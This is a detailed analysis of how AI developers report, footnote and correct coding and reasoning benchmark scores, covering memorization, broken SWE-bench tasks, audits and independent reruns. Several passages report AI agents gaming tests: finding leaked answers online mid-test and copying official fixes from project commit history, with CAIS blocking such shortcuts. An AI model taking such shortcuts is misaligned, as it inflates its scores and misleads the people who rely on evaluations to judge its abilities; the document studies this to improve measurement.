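Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.7 ends with notes on its benchmarks, including one on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. In it, Anthropic writes that its screens flag "a subset of problems" and that with those problems excluded, the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds". The note doesn't include the number of flagged problems, the threshold for flagging them or a score on the remaining problems, nor does it indicate whether the model's system card has these details.

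The Decoder lists Opus 4.6 at 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.7 at 64.3%, a margin of 10.9 points. Anthropic's word "holds" could mean that the margin stays at about 10.9 points or only that it stays above zero. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said a lead remained after the filter, although it had shrunk by up to 3.5 points. A 3.5-point reduction here would leave a margin of 7.4 points.

The claim is still informative because it rules out a real possibility. If Opus 4.7 had solved all the flagged problems and Opus 4.6 none, 80 flagged problems would have been enough to erase the margin, and the filter in the Mythos Preview card removed between 58 and 110 problems from the same benchmark. An outsider could also test the claim by running both models and applying their own filter.

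But Anthropic chose the easiest comparison, between two of its own consecutive models. They probably learned from much of the same data, so remembered answers would raise both scores and partly cancel out in the difference. A buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can't assume the effect would cancel out, and the footnote doesn't cover any rival's model.

According to another note in the same list, Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the Terminus-2 harness with "thinking disabled", meaning that the model didn't reason privately before acting. A week later, OpenAI's table listed 69.4% for Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5, which had run at xhigh effort. If the 69.4% is Anthropic's own figure, as the 64.3% in the row above seems to be, this setting could account for a large part of the 13.3-point gap. OpenAI's table has no mark on that row, and people usually leave out the footnote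 when they copy a score into another table.

### OpenAI's asterisk on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 gives the model's 58.6% score on SWE-bench Pro twice. The score has no asterisk in the running text, but in the detailed coding table near the end, an asterisk follows the row label, "SWE-Bench Pro (Public)". The summary table at the top of the post omits the benchmark.

The post's Chinese edition, *GPT-5.5*, gives the explanation in a single linked sentence directly under the coding table. It translates roughly as "labs have noted signs of memorization in this evaluation," though the Chinese noun could also mean a single lab. Buntz quotes the phrase "evidence of memorization" from the English table.

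The asterisk is on the row label, so it applies to every score in the row, including GPT-5.5's. But as ddxgz points out, OpenAI didn't disclose whether GPT-5.5 itself shows the signs. OpenAI could have checked this itself, because it had the model's patches and the gold patches for these tasks are public. It had also done similar work in its study of SWE-bench Verified, which found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them.

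It also matters which results get a warning and which appear in the summary table. The detailed tables have 37 rows, and 20 of them give a score for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 leads in twelve and Opus 4.7 in eight, none of which are in the summary table. One of those eight, SWE-bench Pro, is the only row in the post with a warning about memorization. BrowseComp, where GPT-5.5 leads by 5.1 points, has no such warning, although Anthropic had reported two weeks earlier that some of the benchmark's answers had leaked online.

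The selection isn't surprising in a launch post, which is an advertisement, but it makes the lone asterisk look self-serving. Still, memorization on SWE-bench was unusually well documented by then. OpenAI could also have deleted the row, as it did in the summary table, and readers of the post would not have known that its new model trailed Opus 4.7 on that benchmark.

### What a reader can work out

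Neither company gives enough information to compare the two models on a clean subset, but simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Let f be the share of SWE-bench Pro problems that Anthropic's screens flagged, and suppose that Opus 4.7 solved all of them. This is the worst case for the model, and it leaves a clean-subset score of

(64.3 − 100f) / (1 − f) percent

That minimum equals GPT-5.5's published 58.6% when f is 5.7/41.4, or about 13.8%, which is 101 of the 731 problems. This is a realistic value because the Mythos Preview filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, although that filter covered different models and f for Opus 4.7 could differ. Opus 4.7 would score at least 61.2% if f were 8%, but could fall to 58.0% if f were 15%.

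The result depends heavily on the assumption that Opus 4.7 solved every flagged problem. If it solved a share p of them, its clean-subset score equals 58.6% when

f = 5.7 / (100p − 58.6)

The screens would have to flag 18.2% of the benchmark (133 problems) if p is 90%, and 26.6% if p is 80%.

Even the break-even point does not settle the comparison, because GPT-5.5's 58.6% is for the full benchmark. Removing the same 101 problems would change that score too.

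| GPT-5.5's result on the 101 flagged problems | GPT-5.5 on the rest | Opus 4.7 on the rest | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all | 52.0% | 58.6% | Opus 4.7 by 6.6 points |
| Solves 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% | Tied |
| Solves none | 68.0% | 58.6% | GPT-5.5 by 9.4 points |

Opus 4.7's published lead over GPT-5.5 is about 42 problems. However many problems the filter removes, the lead disappears only if Opus 4.7 solved at least 42 more of the removed problems than GPT-5.5 did.

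Opus 4.7 would have to lead GPT-5.5 by 38 percentage points on the removed problems if the filter removed 110 of them, or by 72 points if it removed 58. Gaps that large seem unlikely between two models whose makers both train on large amounts of public code, but they are conceivable. In the worst case, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on the flagged problems was between 44 and 65 points.

ddxgz goes further and declares that Opus 4.7's margin over GPT-5.5 "is NOT real". The published figures don't support that. They show that memorization could account for the whole margin, under assumptions that only Anthropic and OpenAI can check.

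GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% is also slightly odd. If a model makes one attempt at each of 731 problems, 428 successes come to 58.5% and 429 come to 58.7%, so no number of successes gives 58.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, left out a few problems or rounded twice. Each of these would change the counts above only slightly, but OpenAI could have explained the figure in one line of a footnote.

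### Scores that developers leave out

MMMU-Pro is a set of university-level questions that combine text and images. Anthropic would normally have reported it for Mythos Preview, but left it out of the card because a large fraction of the images were in the training data. Most of those images came from textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls, which repackage the same material.

Anthropic had tried to prevent this by dropping any training image with the same perceptual hash as a benchmark image. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that normally stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The filter evidently missed many copies. Few of the questions suited the rewriting Anthropic had used on CharXiv. The charts and figures would have been easiest to adapt, but Anthropic thought testing only those would bias the result.

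Even without a score, this explanation gives readers a reason to question other companies' results. OpenAI's post for GPT-5.5 reports MMMU-Pro scores without any warning, with GPT-5.5 at 81.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.5%, both without tools. Anthropic's finding concerns its own training data, but any company that collects text and images from the web could have picked up the same homework sites.

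When a developer omits a result, outsiders can't tell whether it did so on principle or for convenience. Anthropic could have given the same true reason for leaving out MMMU-Pro if Mythos Preview had done badly on it. Publishing the score with a warning would have removed this doubt, but people might have copied the score without the warning. Brown and colleagues had a stronger case for their omissions because they could not extract a reliable clean subset from the tests they left out.

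Most gaps in benchmark tables have no explanation. In OpenAI's detailed tables, 15 of the 37 cells for Opus 4.7 contain only a dash. OpenAI labels three of those rows as internal tests and gives a reason for a fourth, Tau2-bench Telecom. The other eleven dashes could mean that Anthropic hadn't published a score, or that OpenAI hadn't looked for one or had found one and decided not to use it.

OpenAI said it left out its rivals' Tau2-bench scores because they had adjusted the prompts. That is a good reason, since comparing scores from different set-ups can mislead. But OpenAI didn't follow this rule elsewhere. The companies also used different set-ups on Terminal-Bench, yet OpenAI printed its rivals' lower scores without comment. Applying the rule to every row would have left much of the table blank.

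Anthropic handled a similar problem better in the Mythos Preview card. For Terminal-Bench, it added an asterisk to the row with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score to warn readers that the harnesses differed. It also published its own measurement of GPT-5.4, which gave readers some idea of how much the difference might matter.

### Scores from a different model or test

When a score is missing, a developer can fill the cell with the nearest available number. OpenAI's Opus 4.7 column, for example, includes two Opus 4.6 scores, both from GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow connections through a network described in a very long text.

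| GraphWalks task, one million tokens | GPT-5.5 | Score in the Opus 4.7 column |
|---|---|---|
| BFS (searching outward from a starting point) | 45.4% | 41.2% (Opus 4.6) |
| Parents (finding what links to a given point) | 58.5% | 72.0% (Opus 4.6) |

The substitution doesn't obviously favor OpenAI, since its new model does worse than a superseded model in one of the two rows. A labelled substitute also gives readers more information than a dash. But readers may assume that the older model's successor would score at least as high, and new models sometimes do worse than their predecessors on a particular test.

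Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7 contains a less visible substitution. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic used the best reported version of each model available to customers through the developer's API. This favors the rivals, but scores under one model name may belong to different versions. A customer using the ordinary GPT-5.4 might not get the performance shown in the chart.

The substitute can also be a different measurement. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives a single BFS score of 80.0%, covering lengths from 256,000 to one million tokens. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 separate scores of 73.7% at 256,000 and 45.4% at one million. Buntz put the 80.0% beside the 45.4% in his table and rightly warned that the two were only loosely comparable. Even so, if both companies used the same problems, GPT-5.5's combined score must lie between its two separate scores, so Mythos Preview leads by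 at least 6.3 points.

### From silence to results for each problem

The table ranks the ways of disclosing a doubt about contamination by how much each one lets a reader test.

| Disclosure | Example | What a reader can test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | BrowseComp in OpenAI's post for GPT-5.5 | Nothing, and the reader may not know there is a doubt |
| No score, with a reason | MMMU-Pro in the Mythos Preview card | Whether the reason also applies to other models |
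| A warning without numbers | The asterisk on SWE-bench Pro | Whether the benchmark has a problem, but not its effect on any score |
| A conclusion without numbers | The footnote on Opus 4.7 | One specific claim, by repeating the work |
| The share of flagged problems | 29% of PIQA for GPT-3 | The lowest and highest possible scores on the rest |
| A clean-subset score | PIQA and Winograd for GPT-3 | How far the flagged problems raised that model's score |
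| Scores at many thresholds | The curves for Mythos Preview | Whether the result depends on how strict the filter is |
| The flagged problems and each model's result on every problem | Missing from the contamination section of the Mythos Preview card | Any comparison on any subset, with its margin of error |

The ranking doesn't measure honesty, because a developer that found no contamination has nothing to mark, and its unmarked score looks the same as the score of one that never checked. The steps also help some readers more than others. Someone who wants to know whether to trust MMMU-Pro at all will learn more from Anthropic's omission than from a clean-subset score published without an explanation of the filter.

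The easiest improvement to a footnote that gives only a conclusion is to add the share of problems that were flagged. Anthropic must have known how many problems it had removed in order to write its footnote, and adding that number would have taken a few words. Readers could then have used the actual value of f in the formula above. The footnote would still have been short if it had also given the clean-subset scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

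Developers have some good reasons to keep footnotes brief. Most people who read a launch post will never open a system card, and a long technical note under every row would mostly go unread. Even a vague asterisk is better than no warning, because readers who see it know to be careful.

Full lists can also do harm, because a file showing which private test questions a model got right, along with its answers, would reveal the test. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks don't have this problem. Maintainers of private benchmarks could avoid it by giving each question an arbitrary number and publishing only passes and failures, which would let readers compare two models question by question without seeing the questions.

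When a company attaches a warning without numbers to a row where a competitor is ahead, readers will tend to discount the higher score more than the lower one. The competitor can't show that those readers are wrong unless it publishes its own filter analysis. The warning may still be justified. OpenAI later found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which are a good reason to distrust the whole row, though they have nothing to do with which model memorized more.

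OpenAI's asterisk also sets a bad precedent for candor. Anthropic had looked for memorization in its own models and published what it found. OpenAI then added a warning, without numbers, to a row in which an Anthropic model scored highest. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look for memorization, or at least not to publish what they find. OpenAI could have avoided this by screening GPT-5.5's patches and printing the result under its own asterisk.

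## Corrections and withdrawn benchmarks

Some faults in benchmark scores are found only after publication. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the second page now has a dated changelog. Some entries are trivial, such as a 0.1-point fix to an older model's MMMU-Pro score. Others concern leaked answers that the model found online during a test. On 17 February, a better scan of the transcripts found three more such cases on Humanity's Last Exam, and the score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On 6 March, another improved scan lowered two BrowseComp scores, and Anthropic handled the two differently.

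### Marking an answer wrong or asking again

In the single-agent BrowseComp test, one copy of Opus 4.6 researches each question. The new scan found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. That drop of 0.24 percentage points matches three answers out of the benchmark's 1,266 questions.

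In the multi-agent test, where one copy of the model assigns research to other copies, the scan flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, also a loss of three answers.

Marking an answer wrong assumes that the model would have failed without the leak, so the resulting score is a lower limit. Re-running the question assumes that the new blocklist catches every leak and that the second attempt is a fair substitute for the first. The re-run score may be slightly too high, because a model that came across the leak only after its legitimate search had failed gets a second try, which it didn't get on other questions.

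The table shows what each treatment would do to both scores.

| Set-up | Original score | Flagged answers marked wrong | Flagged problems re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% (published) | Between 83.73% and 83.97% |
| Multi-agent | 86.81% | 85.94% | 86.57% (published) |

The multi-agent set-up leads by 2.8 points in the corrected card. If Anthropic had marked all the flagged answers wrong in both tests, the lead would be 2.2 points. The 0.6-point difference is small, but it comes entirely from how the flagged answers were handled.

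Anthropic made the same two kinds of correction to its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Marking nine answers wrong lowered the single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the multi-agent test, the model kept credit for five of 11 flagged problems after a re-run, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. That drop equals seven problems, but the model lost credit for only six. The error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and readers can spot it only because Anthropic published the counts.

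Both corrections have gaps. Anthropic re-checked only the best single-agent configuration, so the chart of Opus 4.6's scores at different token limits combines one corrected point with several unchecked ones. The changelog lists no new scan of the older or rival models in the same comparison. But it does give the date, the old and new scores, the reason and the number of problems, and an earlier copy of the card without a changelog is still online for comparison. Anthropic's next card also seems to use the corrected score, since Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp is 3.2 points and would have been 2.9 with the original score.

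### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic could repair these scores because the questions were sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks were flawed. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three per problem, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

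It picked the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that the instructions left out. One problem from the project pylint could be solved in several ways, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with any other function name failed.
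- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, while its tests covered two more that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
- The other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model would have had less than three points left to gain.

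OpenAI also tested for memorization by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit details from each model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and in the strong cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced one gold patch from a snippet of the task description. Opus 4.5 named the file and the function and reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its patch from the task's identifier alone.

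OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model recalled, so these examples can't show which model's score gained the most. GPT-5.2's results give a better clue to the size of the effect. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its private reasoning which release of the software had introduced the parameter. Some of the passes may have been good guesses rather than memory.

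### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's check for memorized answers had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model had recited a complete gold patch, but this kind of check can't detect badly written tests.

The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to switch. Its writer had used Claude to audit 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task's tests had been copied from a project while it contained a bug, so a correct solution would fail them.

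OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents built on Codex then ran tests and inspected the code several times for each flagged task, before a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis.

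| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with lenient tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the coding test was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the more minor faults, a task whose instructions called for one space when the hidden test expected two.

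Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit could have missed faults in them. Lenient tests are the most likely to have been missed, because the filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts and a lenient test produces few failures. That may be why lenient tests were the most common fault in the LessWrong audit, which used a random sample, but made up little more than a quarter of the engineers' total.

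The audits agree more closely on the share of tasks that are too hard to pass. A commenter on the LessWrong post checked the whole benchmark and estimated that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's engineers found 249 broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 of them, and the remaining 180 make up 24.6% of the benchmark.

### What the faults do to earlier scores

A broken task has faulty instructions or tests, which can lower a model's score. Memorizing a task can raise the score, even if the task has no faults. The two problems need different repairs.

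| Problem | Effect on the old score | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests, or missing or misleading instructions | Usually too low | Drop the task, or fix it and test again |
| Lenient tests | Too high | Write better tests and run them on the saved patches |
| Memorized answer | Too high | Re-score without the suspicious tasks |
| Answer found during the test | Too high | Mark it wrong, or block the leak and re-run |

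One task can have several of these problems at once. For example, a task whose hidden test requires an unstated detail also partly tests whether the model remembers that detail from its training data.

The audit's engineers judged 180 SWE-bench Pro tasks impossible. If they were right about all of them, no model could score above 551 out of 731, or 75.4%. But the best score had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 36 of the 180. The engineers may have been too strict about some of those tasks, or the model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, memorized the answers, or found them during the test. The audit gives no figures that would distinguish these explanations.

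The effect on the April comparison is just as unclear. If both models failed all 180 unfair tasks, Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 would be 7.6 points on the other 551 tasks, compared with 5.7 on the full set. As with memorized problems, the lead on those 551 disappears if Opus 4.7 passed 42 more of the unfair tasks than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty for its own model, since it had the list of broken tasks and could test GPT-5.5 on all of them, but the post announcing the audit doesn't include a corrected score for any model.

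### What OpenAI released, and its stake in the result

The February post names six tasks and shows short exchanges in which the three models recalled answers. It doesn't list the 82 faulty problems or the 31 that GPT-5.2 surprisingly solved. The July post gives totals for the whole benchmark but no labels for individual tasks. The LessWrong writer published the results for all 100 audited tasks, so anyone who disagrees with a judgment can cite the specific task.

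The missing labels matter more because OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, and a company that trails on a test has a motive to find fault with it. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 card, published six days before the first audit, listed GPT-5.2 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. In April, GPT-5.5 trailed both Claude models on SWE-bench Pro.

The way OpenAI chose the first set of problems could also favor its models, even if every judgment was fair. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 tasks. An auditor examines only the 30 that A failed and discards 15 as broken, including five that B had passed. A now scores 70/85 (82.4%) and B scores 65/85 (76.5%). An auditor who started from B's failures could have produced the reverse. The effect on SWE-bench Verified was probably smaller, because o3 was an old model by then and newer OpenAI models passed some of the tasks it failed.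 Starting from tasks that any of several companies' models had failed would have been fairer.

Still, the main finding is hard to dismiss as self-interest. OpenAI criticized a benchmark it had built and then one it had recommended, and it reported memorization in its own model. Outsiders who audited SWE-bench Pro also found many of the same faults.

### Why Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro

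By July, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents, for a different reason. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history. According to VentureBeat, which cites a Datacurve audit that caught Claude models doing this, each model's software environment contained the project's full history, including the official fix. A model could therefore have looked up the answer even if the task was perfectly written and absent from its training data.

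In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index with DeepSWE, a benchmark made by Datacurve. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Fable 5 came first with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 on DeepSWE and up to 84 on the other tests. If the index was already an equal average of three benchmarks, as it is now, replacing the 31 with the 64 would add 33/3, or 11 points, which would explain GPT-5.5's whole rise without any change in the model.

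The company that reported the fault therefore also supplied the replacement, DeepSWE. That doesn't make the report wrong, but it is a reason to check the new test as closely as the old one. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows a revised DeepSWE in September and another benchmark, FrontierCode, in its place in October. The index went through eight versions between May and November, so a score means little without its version number. The history records the removal of SWE-bench Pro in one line without giving a reason, so readers have to learn about the copying elsewhere.

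### Repairing a benchmark

Maintainers can also fix a faulty benchmark and keep using it. For the second version of SWE-bench Pro, they discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging every problem that an automated audit had flagged. They checked each repair by having someone solve the task again without seeing the earlier solution. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the 404 hours would have cost about $40,000, which is modest for a benchmark that companies use to sell their models.

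The maintainers changed 480 tasks, nearly twice the 249 that OpenAI's engineers called broken. A changed task wasn't necessarily unusable, though, because the maintainers also strengthened tests against cheating.

Old scores don't carry over to the new version. Anyone with task-by-task results can remove the 89 discarded tasks from an old score. For a repaired task, they need at least the model's saved patch, which they can grade with the new tests. If the instructions changed, the model has to attempt the task again.

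Artificial Analysis could regrade old attempts when Terminal-Bench 4.1 replaced version 4.0 in November, because the 66 tasks and their instructions stayed the same. The company ran the new graders on the saved output of each attempt, so a change in score could only come from the grading. An attempt kept its old result if the new grader couldn't process it, or if the change came from the grader giving different verdicts on different runs.

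The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also had faults on this scale. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, published a corrected set in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. If an answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, and the best models lose the most because they solve the most problems. Evaluators can fix the score by regrading saved answers. If the error is in the question, the models have to answer the corrected version.

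When one tester fixes a benchmark, other testers don't automatically get the fixes. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says it found and fixed problems in the framework it used to run the benchmark, then released its own copy of the dataset. A score labelled "SWE-bench Pro" may now come from the original tasks, that copy, the second version or the subset that Artificial Analysis used until June.

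### Old system cards after the audits

Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards on 6 March, eleven days after OpenAI's first audit, and corrected BrowseComp scores in both by fractions of a point. The changelogs for that day don't mention SWE-bench Verified, and the Sonnet card still lists scores of 79.6% and 80.8% for the two models without a warning about the faulty tasks.

The audits had more effect on later documents. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same, and by September Anthropic had dropped it from the heading of its software section.

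Anthropic could have added a sentence about the audit without changing any scores. There are fair reasons to leave the scores in old system cards alone. They record what a developer knew when it released a model, and Anthropic could not have recalculated its own scores from OpenAI's totals without knowing which tasks were broken. But a changelog lets a developer correct scores without obscuring the original record, as the BrowseComp entries show.

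OpenAI points out that it also uses benchmark scores in safety decisions, where a test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable and therefore less dangerous. Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could work autonomously include a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found many faults in hard tasks. The damage was probably limited, because Anthropic had already concluded that its benchmarks could no longer rule out the risk by themselves, and it relied mainly on a staff survey and its own judgment of the model's abilities.

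### Ganhotra's audit trail

In response to these cases, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The article, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, is due to appear in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The audit trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

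His strongest complaint is that neither of OpenAI's reversals produced such a trail, because OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks. With the labels for SWE-bench Pro, anyone who had a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its score without the broken tasks. Anthropic could have done this for Opus 4.7 within minutes.

SWE-bench Verified is a harder case for the proposal. It came with an account of its review in 2024, including how many problems the engineers examined and how many they kept, but at least 82 faulty problems still got through. A reader who trusted the benchmark because of that account would have been misled for eighteen months. The rule about unstated details would have helped more, because writing those details down for each task should have exposed most of the 49 problems with overly specific tests.

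But that list would also give future models the answers, since they can learn from a public document that a task needs a function called `get_annotation`. OpenAI's post already includes this detail and three gold patches. Maintainers could publish only a label such as "broken" or "sound" while a benchmark is in use and release the explanations when they retire it. SWE-bench Pro's designers tried putting the details into the instructions instead. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the instructions often go far beyond what the tests check, so they tell the model how to solve the task.

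Anthropic had already scanned for leaked answers when it first published the BrowseComp scores it later corrected, so an audit trail from that day would have looked complete. More cases turned up only after the scan improved. An audit trail therefore needs dates and revisions, and someone has to keep running the checks after launch, even when the developer has a newer model to promote.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for benchmarks that companies build and keep private. In its post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the model scored 73.1% on one such benchmark, Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but says nothing about how it composed or checked the tasks. An audit trail would be useful even if the tasks stayed private, because a company that had to state how many tasks it reviewed and how many it rejected would at least have to review them. Outsiders still couldn't confirm the numbers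 unless OpenAI let one of them see the tasks.

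## What outsiders can verify

Anyone who can pay for a model can check some of its benchmark scores. Other scores depend on tasks, training data or model versions that only the developer has, so outsiders can check these scores only if the developer gives them access.

### Re-running a score through the paid interface

The most direct check is to buy access to a model through its API (the interface for programmers), run the public benchmark and compare the result with the published score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did this with three OpenAI models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, running them at xhigh effort in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 52.1%, almost the same as OpenAI's reported 52.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, three points below OpenAI's figure, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.7%, 3.7 points below.

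Chance could just barely explain differences of that size. If the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the difference between two runs of 731 tasks would have a standard error of 2.6 points. Real models solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, so the true standard error is smaller.

CAIS had also made the test stricter. To stop agents from looking up the official fix, it moved each project's history to a hidden folder until grading and blocked five GitHub addresses. It published transcripts of agents taking such shortcuts and warned that stronger models might find others. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, which repeats the 57.7% for GPT-5.4, OpenAI doesn't say whether its own runs had similar blocks. CAIS's score could therefore be three points lower because GPT-5.4 looked up some answers in OpenAI's runs, because CAIS used a weaker set-up, or by chance.

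A university or a small nonprofit could do a re-run, but it would need substantial equipment. CAIS gave each task eight processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes, and its 731 software environments took up 2.3 terabytes. If every task ran to the limit, testing one model would take about 1,200 hours of machine time, though many tasks can run at once.

The model on sale may differ from the one the developer tested. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.5 tests in a research environment, and Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some customers' requests to an older model. Customers also see less than the developer does. Some of OpenAI's best evidence of memorization in GPT-5.2 came from the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers in full.

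### Uniform tests by third parties

CAIS runs every model on its public dashboard in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model a command line as its only tool. It published some of these scores alongside the developers' own.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex CLI | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
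| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

In the developers' launch documents, GPT-5.4 scores 4.3 points higher than Opus 4.6. CAIS tested the models under uniform conditions, and on its dashboard GPT-5.4 scores 6.2 points lower than Opus 4.6 and slightly lower than the older Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's models score lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex CLI, by about four points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for the older GPT-5, while the Claude models match or beat their published scores in Terminus-2. Because the uniform test measures only how well each model works with a bare command line, these results don't show that OpenAI exaggerated or that Anthropic was modest.

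Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, also tests models in a single harness. In its first runs, with SWE-Agent, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 led with about 23%, while the older GPT-4o scored 4.9%. Both leading models came out before the benchmark, so their launch documents had no SWE-bench Pro scores to compare with Scale's. According to CAIS, SWE-Agent originally restored the code to its state before the fix but left the full history readable. If Scale used it unchanged, the models could have looked up the fixes, though their low scores suggest that they seldom did.

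Scale has two advantages over other testers. It can run the 276 private tasks, which neither CAIS nor the developers' customers can see, and it examines results by project. Scale Labs reports that on some projects no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solved over half. A lead that comes mostly from one or two projects is weaker evidence of general skill than the same lead spread across all of them.

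Other organizations run uniform tests on other benchmarks, including Artificial Analysis on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ARC Prize with its two harnesses. All of them depend on developers to sell or lend them their models.

### Testing for memorization without the training data

Outsiders can't search a company's training data for benchmark problems, but they can ask a model questions it should be able to answer only if it has seen those problems. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. They gave each model the name of a software project and the text of a bug report, without any of the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the official fix.

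OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This result alone proves little, because bug reports often contain clues and a good programmer may know a popular project's layout. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three other sets of tasks. The averages below use the accuracies printed in their chart.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | o3 | Average of the ten models |
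|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67.0% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63.5% |
| Newer bug reports from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50.0% |
| Seven popular projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 55% | 50.4% |

(The paper's text gives 53% as the highest accuracy on the outside projects, but the chart has Claude 4 Opus at 56%.)

Some of the bug reports name a file or quote an import statement. Without those reports, o3's accuracy was 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside projects, so the gap grew slightly.

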